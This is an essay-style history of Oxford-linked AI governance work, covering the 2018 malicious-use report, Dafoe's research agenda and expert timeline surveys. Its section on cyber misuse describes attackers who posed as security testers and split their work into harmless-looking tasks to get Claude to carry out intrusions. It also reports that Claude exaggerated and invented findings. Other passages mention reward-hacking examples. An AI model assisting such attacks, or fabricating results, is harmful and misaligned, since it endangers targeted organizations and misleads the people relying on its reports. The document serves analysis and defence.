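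There is little sign that governments used the list in this way. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of the influence of the university's research up to 2020, lists the chapter among six main publications but does not trace any particular policy to it. Another of the six is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for distributing the benefits of AI that Dafoe and Flynn helped to write. It resembles the desideratum of universal benefit, but the university presents it as developing an economic idea in *Superintelligence*.

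## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had written about machines that nobody had yet built. In February 2018, Dafoe and Flynn published a report with 24 other people on AI that already existed, at least in research laboratories, or seemed plausible within five years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) discusses how to forecast, prevent and, where necessary, limit the harm that criminals, terrorists and governments might do with such AI.

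### The Oxford workshop and the limits of the report

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage chaired it with Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 36 listed participants included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and the organizers sought out specialists in computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defenses in groups. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which defensive measures looked useful and tractable.

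A year of further research and drafting followed. The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), which was written for the Future of Life Institute, a funder of the report. The institutions included the Oxford and Cambridge centers, OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank in Washington. The report acknowledges that many disagreements remained among its authors.

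Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This excluded accidents, which they assigned to AI safety. They also excluded indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as companies that neglect safety to beat one another. They called these dangers real, important and urgent, but beyond the document's scope. In the conclusion, they briefly discussed long-run risks and warned that very capable systems might one day serve whatever goals their holder gave them.

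These limits made the subject manageable, but they also excluded what some workshop participants considered the biggest threat, the concentration of power in the few organizations that control AI. The report mentions this concern in an appendix and sets it aside as a systemic problem.

### How AI was expected to change attacks

The argument starts from six properties of AI:

- People can turn it to beneficial or harmful ends, which is what "dual use" means. A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to repair them.
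- It is often efficient and scalable. A trained system may do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can do much more of the task by adding computing power or making copies.
- It can exceed human ability, as it already had at chess and Go.
- It can give attackers anonymity and psychological distance from their victims.
- It spreads quickly. Researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with source code.
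- It has weaknesses that people lack. For example, changing a few pixels can make a program misread a picture of a stop sign that any driver would recognize.

Brundage and colleagues derived three changes from these properties, all of which they expected unless defenders prepared.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI would expand existing threats. Its main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message to deceive one particular person. Spear phishing works better than bulk fraud, but it takes skilled labor to research the victim and write something plausible, so attackers save it for valuable targets. If software did that work, more people could attempt it, existing attackers could do so far more often, and less valuable targets would become worth the effort.

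*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also suggested that distance might make people more willing to attack. It cited military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and often develop post-traumatic stress. Their stress shows how much remote killing can affect the people who do it, but it is weak evidence that removing the stress would lead to more attacks.

New threats would appear, because AI can do things that no human attacker could. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand. Defenders who adopted AI would also acquire its weaknesses. If one model controlled many robots, one successful attack on that model could make them all fail at once.

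*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that typical attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. Attackers have usually had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones, and AI makes that trade-off less severe. The report also predicted that attacks would be harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

Most of the six properties help defenders as well. A spam filter is efficient and scalable, and it improves as a company applies it to more people's mail. The properties therefore explain why both sides would use AI, but not which side would gain more. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not claim to have settled the long-term balance.

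### Digital, physical and political security

In the digital domain, the evidence in 2018 was mainly demonstrations by security researchers. One team had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links in them, which could have been malicious. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they noted that investigators would struggle to tell one from human work or simple automation. In a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62 percent of respondents expected such attacks within a year. But the program that won a 2016 hacking contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, had done poorly against human experts.

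*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* expressed more concern about a gap between attack and defense in the physical domain. The Islamic State had already carried out attacks from the air using cheap drones controlled remotely by people, and software for recognizing faces, navigating and coordinating groups of robots was freely available. Autonomy would let one person do more damage. Defenses such as radar, nets and lasers were expensive, so they protected airports and military bases but not crowds. The report saw one advantage for regulators in the fact that a single manufacturer, DJI, held about 70 percent of the world market for consumer drones, which made hardware easier to control than software.

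*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined political security as a society's ability to hold truthful and free discussions and to carry out just policies. Fabricated video, targeted propaganda and automated surveillance all threatened it. According to the report, authoritarian governments had the most to gain, since many already collected data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it. Convincing forgeries would also help guilty people, who could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. While the report was being written, Reddit users began to post pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces. Reddit and other sites then cracked down, which, according to the report, had probably slowed the spread of the technique at least somewhat.

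Several short stories illustrate the three domains. In one, a man named Avinash is angry about cyberattacks and corruption, and some of the news that angers him is false. He posts long complaints online, urges people to protest, and buys materials for a demonstration in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his office and says that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. When Avinash objects, the officer replies that nobody can argue with 99.9 percent accuracy.

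The officer is wrong about that. Suppose the system watches a million people, of whom 100 are dangerous, and it judges 99.9 percent of each group correctly. It will flag nearly all of the 100 dangerous people, but also about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly ten out of eleven people it flags will be innocent. The definition of malicious use is also hard to apply to this story, because the police would say that they were protecting public security, and whether their system counts as an attack on it depends on who is judging. The report conceded that readers with different views of what was malicious could apply much of its analysis.

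*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that defenders would do best where a solution was visible, needed little coordination and suited existing incentives, as when a company looks for flaws in its own software. It also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Governments and large companies would get new defenses first, while small businesses, poor states and individuals would depend on protection built into the products they used. Large technology companies would often provide that protection, so better security could also concentrate data and power.

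### Recommendations and research areas

Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI. They also recommended that AI researchers and engineers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. Both recommendations were meant to prevent a vicious circle that worried the workshop's participants. Officials who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and researchers who feared bad rules and a bad reputation might avoid the subject, leaving officials even less informed.

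The other two recommendations were for the AI community as a whole, including its policy specialists. It should adopt good practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. It should also bring more people into the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* then proposed four priority areas for research. It was less precise about who should work on them, but its questions indicate who was intended.

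| Priority area | Examples | Who would need to act |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from and with the cybersecurity community | Staged attacks to find weaknesses, confidential reporting of flaws, security features in AI chips | AI developers, security researchers and hardware makers |
| Exploring different openness models | Assessing the risks of some research before publication | AI researchers and the organizations that publish or host their work |
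| Promoting a culture of responsibility | Ethics teaching, professional standards, protection for whistleblowers | AI researchers, their employers and educators |
| Developing technological and policy solutions | Privacy protection, shared defensive tools, monitoring of computing hardware | Legislators, regulators, companies and researchers |

The report's recommendations are cautious. They set no deadlines and propose no particular law or agency, and the report warns that ill-considered government action could do harm. Most of its specific ideas appear as questions in an appendix, such as whether the law should punish people who poison a model's training data as it punishes hackers, or whether programs that talk to people should have to identify themselves as machines.

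### Reception in 2018

Much of the publicity was alarming, including some from the authors' own side. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* quoted a co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying that the world could become "fraught with day-to-day hazards" from the misuse of AI. He was speaking of the next five to ten years, although the report covered only technologies plausible within five. Gizmodo also wrote of alarm bells and repeated the five-to-ten-year period.

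A skeptical blog post, *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report* (2018), counted 38 pages on what could go wrong. The report's main text has eight pages on responses, and the appendix adds about twenty more. Brundage and colleagues had already explained this imbalance by saying that they wanted to draw attention to measures that deserved study rather than make detailed proposals that might prove unworkable.

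*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* answered the charge of speculation by presenting its scenarios as plausible illustrations. It said that some might not be technically possible within five years and that others were already happening on a small scale. This description is fair, but the report attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so a reader in government could not tell which to prepare for first.

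The passages on openness could also be read as a case for secrecy. The authors replied that they wanted a discussion of when to hold back research, not a general rule, and that no company should use fear of misuse as an excuse to protect a commercial advantage.

### Evidence on cyber misuse

Much of the later evidence on misuse comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the report's 26 authors, listed last in order of contribution. Anthropic can see activity that outsiders cannot, but it decides which cases to publish, and it promotes Claude as a tool for defenders.

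Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human operator for five to twenty minutes.

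Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Its report does not include data that would let outsiders check the figure, and the company could see only the work that passed through Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The case fits much of the 2018 framework. The group needed little human effort to run many intrusions at once, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, as one would expect if attack capabilities spread easily. The case is weaker evidence that AI brings in new attackers, because this group already had ample resources.

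Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks harder to trace, but in this case the attackers used a commercial service whose owner could examine their activity. An attacker who runs a model on their own computers would not leave such a trail.

The attackers exploited a flaw in an AI system, as the report had predicted, but the system was their own tool, Claude, rather than part of a victim's defenses. They persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. The report had raised the question of how well a company that provides AI as a service could tell whether a customer's use was malicious. Anthropic recognized this campaign, but only after it was under way.

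Better evidence about new attackers came in 2026, when Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to coordinate AI and other tools, rather than technical skill. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and do not show how common misuse is or how many of these users could have done the same work without AI.

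In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader set of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covering operations it had disrupted since December 2025. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that the cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. The undergraduates are closer than the 2025 spies to the new attackers that Brundage and colleagues expected. A few selected cases cannot establish Anthropic's claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the company said that the cases were the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse.

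Timing is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attacks using machine learning were likely "soon". The espionage campaign came more than seven years later, outside the report's five-year horizon, but it was far more autonomous than most of the attacks they described, so it does not show whether simpler AI-assisted attacks, such as automated spear phishing, came as soon as predicted.

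### Political and physical attacks

Anthropic also disrupted state surveillance and influence campaigns, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, which said that the company's cases had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. This supports the expectation that people would use AI both to watch populations and to influence them. But finding an influence campaign doesn't show how many people it persuaded. The 2018 report likewise said there was evidence that automated accounts helped to spread false news, but that it was unclear how far those accounts shaped public opinion.

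The same set of cases included work on conventional weapons, which gives some support to the report's concern about physical attacks. But developing a weapon falls far short of the attacks in the report's scenarios, such as swarms of drones that seek out particular people. Anthropic's records are also unlikely to capture those attacks, because someone who assembles a drone from commercial parts and free navigation software may never need a chatbot. The company's cases are therefore much weaker evidence about the physical predictions than about the digital ones.

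### Biology

Anthropic sorted its 2026 cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, conventional weapons, biological misuse and distillation. The first six have counterparts in the 2018 report. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's, resembles a digital threat the report lists, the copying of a company's model by repeatedly querying it.

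Brundage and colleagues did not discuss whether AI might help someone make a biological weapon, although one of the workshop's participants came from an organization devoted to reducing biological risks. They mentioned biology only as a source of lessons. They listed biological engineering among older dual-use technologies, cited the debate over experiments that make organisms more dangerous as an example of healthy argument about what to publish, and recalled the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which promoted a moratorium on certain experiments.

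By September 2026, Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had restricted its latest models' help with biological work that could serve that purpose, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A blocked attempt shows that somebody sought help, but not how much closer to a weapon the help would have brought them. The 2018 report's omission of this danger still matters, because a reader who relied on its three domains would have had no reason to plan for it.

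### The authors' later work

Belfield, one of the Cambridge co-authors, discussed the report in a later article and kept its basic premise that AI, like other powerful technologies, can both help and harm. The report's effect on policy is hard to trace. A House of Lords committee recommended requiring applicants for AI research grants to show that they understood how others might misuse their work, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues asked of researchers. But the University of Oxford links that recommendation to Bostrom's October 2017 testimony and to written evidence from FHI, not to the report.

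Brundage and Dafoe later contributed to a 2020 report, led by OpenAI, on how AI developers could support their safety claims with evidence that others can check. According to the University of Oxford, its recommendations included stronger outside audits and standards for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI said it would adopt several of them. In 2018 Brundage and his co-authors had mostly asked developers to behave responsibly, whereas the 2020 proposals would make it easier for others to check whether they did.

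## The 2018 research agenda on AI governance and its technical landscape

Brundage and colleagues had considered only deliberate attacks with AI that seemed plausible within five years. Six months later, on 27 August 2018, Dafoe published version 1.0 of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which covered a much broader set of questions and which he had first drafted in July 2017. He meant it to introduce researchers to the field, but warned that learning it could still take them several months.

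### Purpose, scope and structure

Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, though he explained in the preface that this did not necessarily mean he thought them likely or the most important. He focused on dangers over opportunities because dangers often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. He was also writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, so the agenda contains little to persuade readers who do not.

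The agenda starts from a hypothetical scenario set one year in the future. A leading AI laboratory sees that a big push would probably give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategically important fields, such as hacking, persuasion, lie detection, military intelligence or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capability will come first, how several small advances might combine into a large one, or how hard it will be to make the systems safe. Dafoe saw the AI governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

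He described four sources of catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian governments far harder to remove.
- AI could tempt a great power to strike first, or speed up a crisis until people could no longer manage it, and either could lead to nuclear war.
- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, which might end in extinction. Dafoe thought this much more likely if laboratories or countries were racing.
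- Even if the world avoided those three disasters, constant competition could force everyone to keep giving up things they value in order to hold on to wealth and power.

In each case, much of the harm falls on people who did not cause it, including people in other countries and later generations. Dafoe therefore thought that building the right institutions was plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. Sufficiency is more doubtful than necessity, because the right institutions would not be enough if no realistic amount of time and care could make a superhuman system safe. Dafoe took that possibility seriously later in the same document.

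The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe compared to building a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the building materials and their limits, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like studying the conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance is like studying the master plan they might agree on. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe added "policy" as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into near-term action. The 2018 agenda makes few recommendations that a government could carry out.

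Dafoe advised researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. A question is more likely to be important if it bears directly on an urgent decision, and more likely to be tractable if a researcher can study it in isolation or reduce it to a matter of fact. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer would not add directly to anyone's profit or power. He did not rank the questions, because he thought the field needed a wide range of work and that people should specialize. His simplest rule was to start with whatever question most interested the reader. This is reasonable advice for an individual researcher, but it doesn't help a funder divide a budget.

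### How AI could advance suddenly

The first question in the technical landscape is whether many transformative capabilities could arrive at about the same time. If so, Dafoe wrote, much of the work on which kinds of AI will come first would be unproductive. He listed several ways in which it could happen:

- Many tasks may depend on one common ability. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units, had already brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech and games.
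- Researchers may remove a bottleneck. Powered flight, for example, had to wait for better engines.
- An important input may already exist in surplus, which Dafoe called an overhang. It could consist of idle computers, digitized textbooks that no machine has yet learned from, or simple improvements to algorithms that nobody has noticed.
- Advances may reinforce one another. A system that understands language could build large datasets cheaply, and training on those datasets could improve its understanding of language.
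- AI may become good at AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next.
- Investment may rise very quickly.
- A system may cost far more to develop than to run, in which case its owner could use the computers that trained it to run thousands of copies.

A footnote illustrates bottlenecks and overhangs with the function f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z), in which progress equals the level of the scarcest input. X could stand for algorithms, Y for data and Z for computing power.

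1. In a bottleneck, X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 1, so progress is 0. If researchers raise X to 1, progress jumps to 1, because the data and computing power were already waiting.
2. In an overhang, X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, so progress is again 0. More computing power would achieve nothing, and neither would better algorithms alone. Once X and Y both reach 1, progress jumps to 1 without anyone buying another computer.

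The jump is larger when the other inputs are further ahead. If data and computing power are at 10 and algorithms are at 1, better algorithms alone could raise progress tenfold. But in this function, no input can replace another. If extra computing power can partly make up for poor algorithms, developers will already have used some of the surplus, and a breakthrough will produce a smaller jump.

Dafoe named Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who had argued for rapid general progress. Skeptics included Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They could point out that progress in AI, as in most technology, had usually been gradual, uneven and spread across many organizations. Dafoe added that if this pattern continued, some transformative capabilities would arrive long before others, but he did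 not choose between the two sides.

### The AI production function and computing power

Economists use a production function to relate a process's inputs to its output. Dafoe wanted one for AI, with computing power, talent, data, insight, money and time as inputs. He asked how much performance improves with inputs that money can buy, and how easily a newcomer could enter the field or overtake the leaders. If purchased inputs matter most, the richest companies and countries should stay ahead, but a small team has a better chance if progress depends on rare insights.

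He also wanted competing theories of AI progress to yield explicit predictions that others could compare and check. In 2018 experts made occasional predictions and perhaps changed their minds afterwards, but nobody calculated how far off the predictions were. Accurate models would help people forecast AI, and models that failed would at least provide "hard evidence of our ignorance".

One trend he cited came from a May 2018 OpenAI blog post, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over about five years. That is about 3.4 doublings, or roughly elevenfold growth, each year.

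The price of computing was falling much more slowly. AI Impacts had found that the computing a dollar could buy was doubling every three to five years, compared with every 1.2 years over a longer period. Doubling in three to five years means an improvement of only 15 to 26 percent a year. To keep training runs growing elevenfold each year, developers would have had to spend about nine times as much each year. A $1 million run would have been followed by one costing about $80 million two years later and more than $6 billion after four. The trend was good evidence that investment had surged, but developers could not have sustained it for long at those prices.

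Long extrapolations are also very sensitive to the growth rate. Training compute grows about 13,000-fold in four years if it doubles every 3.5 months, but 256-fold if it doubles every six months. Dafoe warned that extrapolating an input works best when there is good reason to expect the trend to continue and when the input reliably predicts results that people care about. Amodei and Hernandez had measured how much compute developers used, which does not by itself show how much more capable their systems became.

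### Strategic properties

Dafoe also asked how new AI capabilities would change relations between rivals. A technology is defense-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and offense-biased if the reverse is true. He expected defense-biased technology to make a world of several powers more stable. He distinguished both from destruction bias, where something valuable is easy to destroy but may be hard to capture.

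The evidence on offense and defense was thin. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued that narrow systems built for defense would beat general ones because they were specialized. Dafoe replied that the same reasoning should favor narrow systems built for attack.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit for whoever develops or uses a capability first, and it gives competitors a reason to hurry. The extreme case is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had called a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough for complete world domination. Dual use matters here for a different reason than in the malicious use report, because countries will find it hard to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement if a military AI project looks the same from outside as a commercial one.

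Some AI capabilities could help rivals cooperate, for example by mediating disputes or by monitoring a treaty without exposing each side's secrets. Dafoe asked whether AI that gives wise advice would arrive before AI that makes a crippling cyberattack possible, since the order could determine whether leaders had good advice when they most needed it.

Dafoe considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) more strategically relevant if broad reasoning brings many other abilities with it, if those abilities would transform the world, and if they arrive before narrower systems do so. He thought the last condition could easily fail, because AI that excels at surveillance, hacking or even invention might be much easier to build than AGI. A government that watched only for AGI could then miss the narrower systems that mattered first.

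### How hard it is to make AI safe

Dafoe distinguished accidents in which a system is "too dumb" from those in which it is "too clever". The "flash crash" of 2010 was an accident of the first kind. Automated trading programs made about 20,000 erroneous trades, and American financial markets briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Automatic safety mechanisms, rather than people acting in real time, stopped the fall. In "too clever" accidents, a system finds a solution its designers did not want. A program trained to race boats in a video game learned to collect reward by driving in circles. Another, meant to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a regular signal, instead evolved a radio receiver that picked up the signal from nearby computers.

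He proposed a "safety production function" that relates a system's safety to what its developers put into it. The inputs include money, talent, computing power and time for evaluation, as well as limits on what the system can do and a culture in which staff report risks. He then set out a scale of views on how much safety costs and applied it to a system that costs $1 billion to develop.

| View | Cost of safety, as a share of development cost | For a $1 billion system |
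|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 10 percent | $10 million to $100 million |
| Medium | 10 to 100 percent | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100 percent | More than $1 billion |

People who hold the medium view can still disagree about the outcome. Some think companies already have enough reason to pay for safety, since no company wants to sell a product that fails. Others expect companies to start paying after a few accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and angry customers, which depends on the world being able to recover from those accidents. Another group thinks incentives will never be quite right but that humanity will muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. The pessimists expect profit, ambition and overconfidence to outweigh concern for safety, particularly if reckless development produces no warning accidents. Dafoe listed "we don't know"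 as a separate view and gave no probability for any of them.

The governance problem depends on how much performance a developer must give up for safety and how much it loses by performing less well than its rivals. Suppose safety makes a product 10 percent worse. If that reduces the developer's sales by about 10 percent, ordinary regulation may be enough. If the best product takes the whole market, or the strongest military system decides a war, the developer could lose everything because of the same 10 percent. Dafoe concluded that the world could manage without radical new institutions if the sacrifices were small and the rewards for being ahead were modest, but that it might need much more extreme measures if either were large.

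The nature of the safety problem would also affect which measures could work. If a system's goals could be separated from its capabilities, inspectors might check the goals without learning the developer's technical secrets, and officials who were not engineers could debate them. If only the people building a system could tell that it was dangerous, it would matter more to protect whistleblowers and include scientists in major decisions.

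### The expert survey and its later rounds

The main evidence on timing came from a survey that Dafoe had helped run. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded between May and June 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

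The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported an earlier survey, used a looser definition that covered only most professions. The median respondent to that earlier survey gave an even chance of machines reaching this lower threshold around 2040 to 2050.

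Grace and colleagues asked their questions about dates in two forms, using each half the time. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45. For the automation of every occupation, the corresponding figures were 20 and 122 years.

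Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with undergraduate degrees from North America. Respondents resembled nonrespondents in seniority, citations and country of origin, so the sample was probably not badly skewed in those respects. But it is hard to trust a forecast that changes by decades depending on the wording of the question or where the respondent went to college.

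Dafoe also took his evidence on danger from the survey. He wrote that most respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that superhuman AI would turn out bad or worse. The published medians were 10 percent for a bad outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. If Dafoe added them, his 15 percent figure is unreliable, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians, though this problem does not affect the 5 percent figure.

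Grace led three more rounds of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, summarizes the December 2024 round, whose results appeared only in September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
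|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date depends partly on how the question was asked, though the trend does not obviously do so. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year gave an even chance within 17 years, while those asked to name a probability put it 34 years away. All three rounds from 2016 to 2023 combined both kinds of question. The 2023 round also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers.

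The gap between the date for every task and the date for every occupation, which is always at least 56 years later, is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and found that by 2023 researchers had moved 15 of them to later dates, even though they expected machines to master all tasks sooner. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that researchers' expectations have shifted than that any particular date is right.

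Portfolio also reported that the 2024 round had a response rate of 10 percent and probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The median respondent in that round gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, compared with 5 percent a year earlier.

Newer forecasts come closer to the comparable predictions Dafoe wanted. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the hours a skilled human would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours when its 2026 survey began on 20 April. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours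 by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. People with strong forecasting records expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, while the public expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2037.

The experts' long-range forecast was too cautious given their short-range one, unless they expected progress to slow sharply. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the record would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. METR releases measurements regularly, so both forecasts can be checked within a few years, unlike a forecast for 2116.

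### Self-accelerating AI research

Dafoe's condition for the strongest kind of self-improvement is an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1", meaning that each round of progress must lead to a larger one. Suppose an AI system improves its successor by 10 units, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 20, so AI can improve itself for many generations without causing an intelligence explosion. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the gains run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing.

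In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and a 20 percent chance that the pace of technological progress would increase explosively in that time. Neither median had changed in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though researchers had come to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. In all three rounds, respondents also gave about an even chance that a feedback loop in research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

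By late 2026, some systems could carry out part of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes to its own code, including changes that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes this result and adds that such systems do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. They show that the parameter exists, but not that it is above 1.

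Researchers also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26 percent said AI capable of it already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years and 35 percent in three to 25 years. The poll was small, and its definition required only that a system help to build a better version of itself that could continue the process with little human involvement. A system could meet that definition even if the gains shrank with each new version.

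The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone further and predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Measuring the acceleration is harder than forecasting it, because researchers would have to follow several generations of AI systems and separate AI's contribution from that of extra money, computing power and staff, which can also speed up progress.

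## AI politics and ideal governance in the 2018 agenda

The second part of Dafoe's 2018 agenda, AI politics, concerns conflict and cooperation among firms, governments, publics and researchers. It addresses who will control AI and what they will use it for, which even an accurate forecast of AI progress would not show. Politics will largely determine whether corporate profit, national security, public opinion or researchers' own ethics guides AI development.

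### Rulers and citizens

Dafoe named six factors that help to determine whether a government is liberal and democratic. AI could plausibly alter all of them:

- **Distribution of wealth.** Control over a country's economic assets could pass to fewer people.
- **Surveillance.** Search queries, emails, location data and face recognition may reveal what people do and intend, and whom they know. This favors whoever can use the data, most likely the state.
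- **Repression.** A state could use maps of social networks to find opposition groups, and autonomous weapons to suppress them.
- **Persuasion.** Tailored propaganda could become cheap enough to reach everyone.
- **Personal advisors.** An AI assistant could help citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort.
- **Collective action.** Software could find people who share a neglected political position and help them act together.

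The argument about repression starts from a ruler's need for officers who will pass on an order to fire on a crowd and soldiers who will obey it. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that many authoritarian governments had fallen because the army would not shoot citizens. Autonomous weapons that took orders directly from the ruler would remove the need for soldiers' consent. The mechanism is plausible, but it requires a chain of command with almost nobody in it. Engineers would still have to maintain the weapons and their software, and they could refuse too. But there would be far fewer engineers than the soldiers the weapons replaced, so they would be easier to reward or watch.

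Some of the same technology could help citizens. In one of Dafoe's examples, an American who prefers a third party but does not want to waste a vote promises to support it if 40 percent of other voters agree to do the same. If software collects these promises and finds that 45 percent of voters have made them, those voters can all switch at once, and the party wins unless more than four-fifths of the remaining voters unite behind one rival. If only 35 percent agree, nobody switches, so no votes are wasted. The scheme's weakness is that nobody could check who kept their promise, because ballots are secret.

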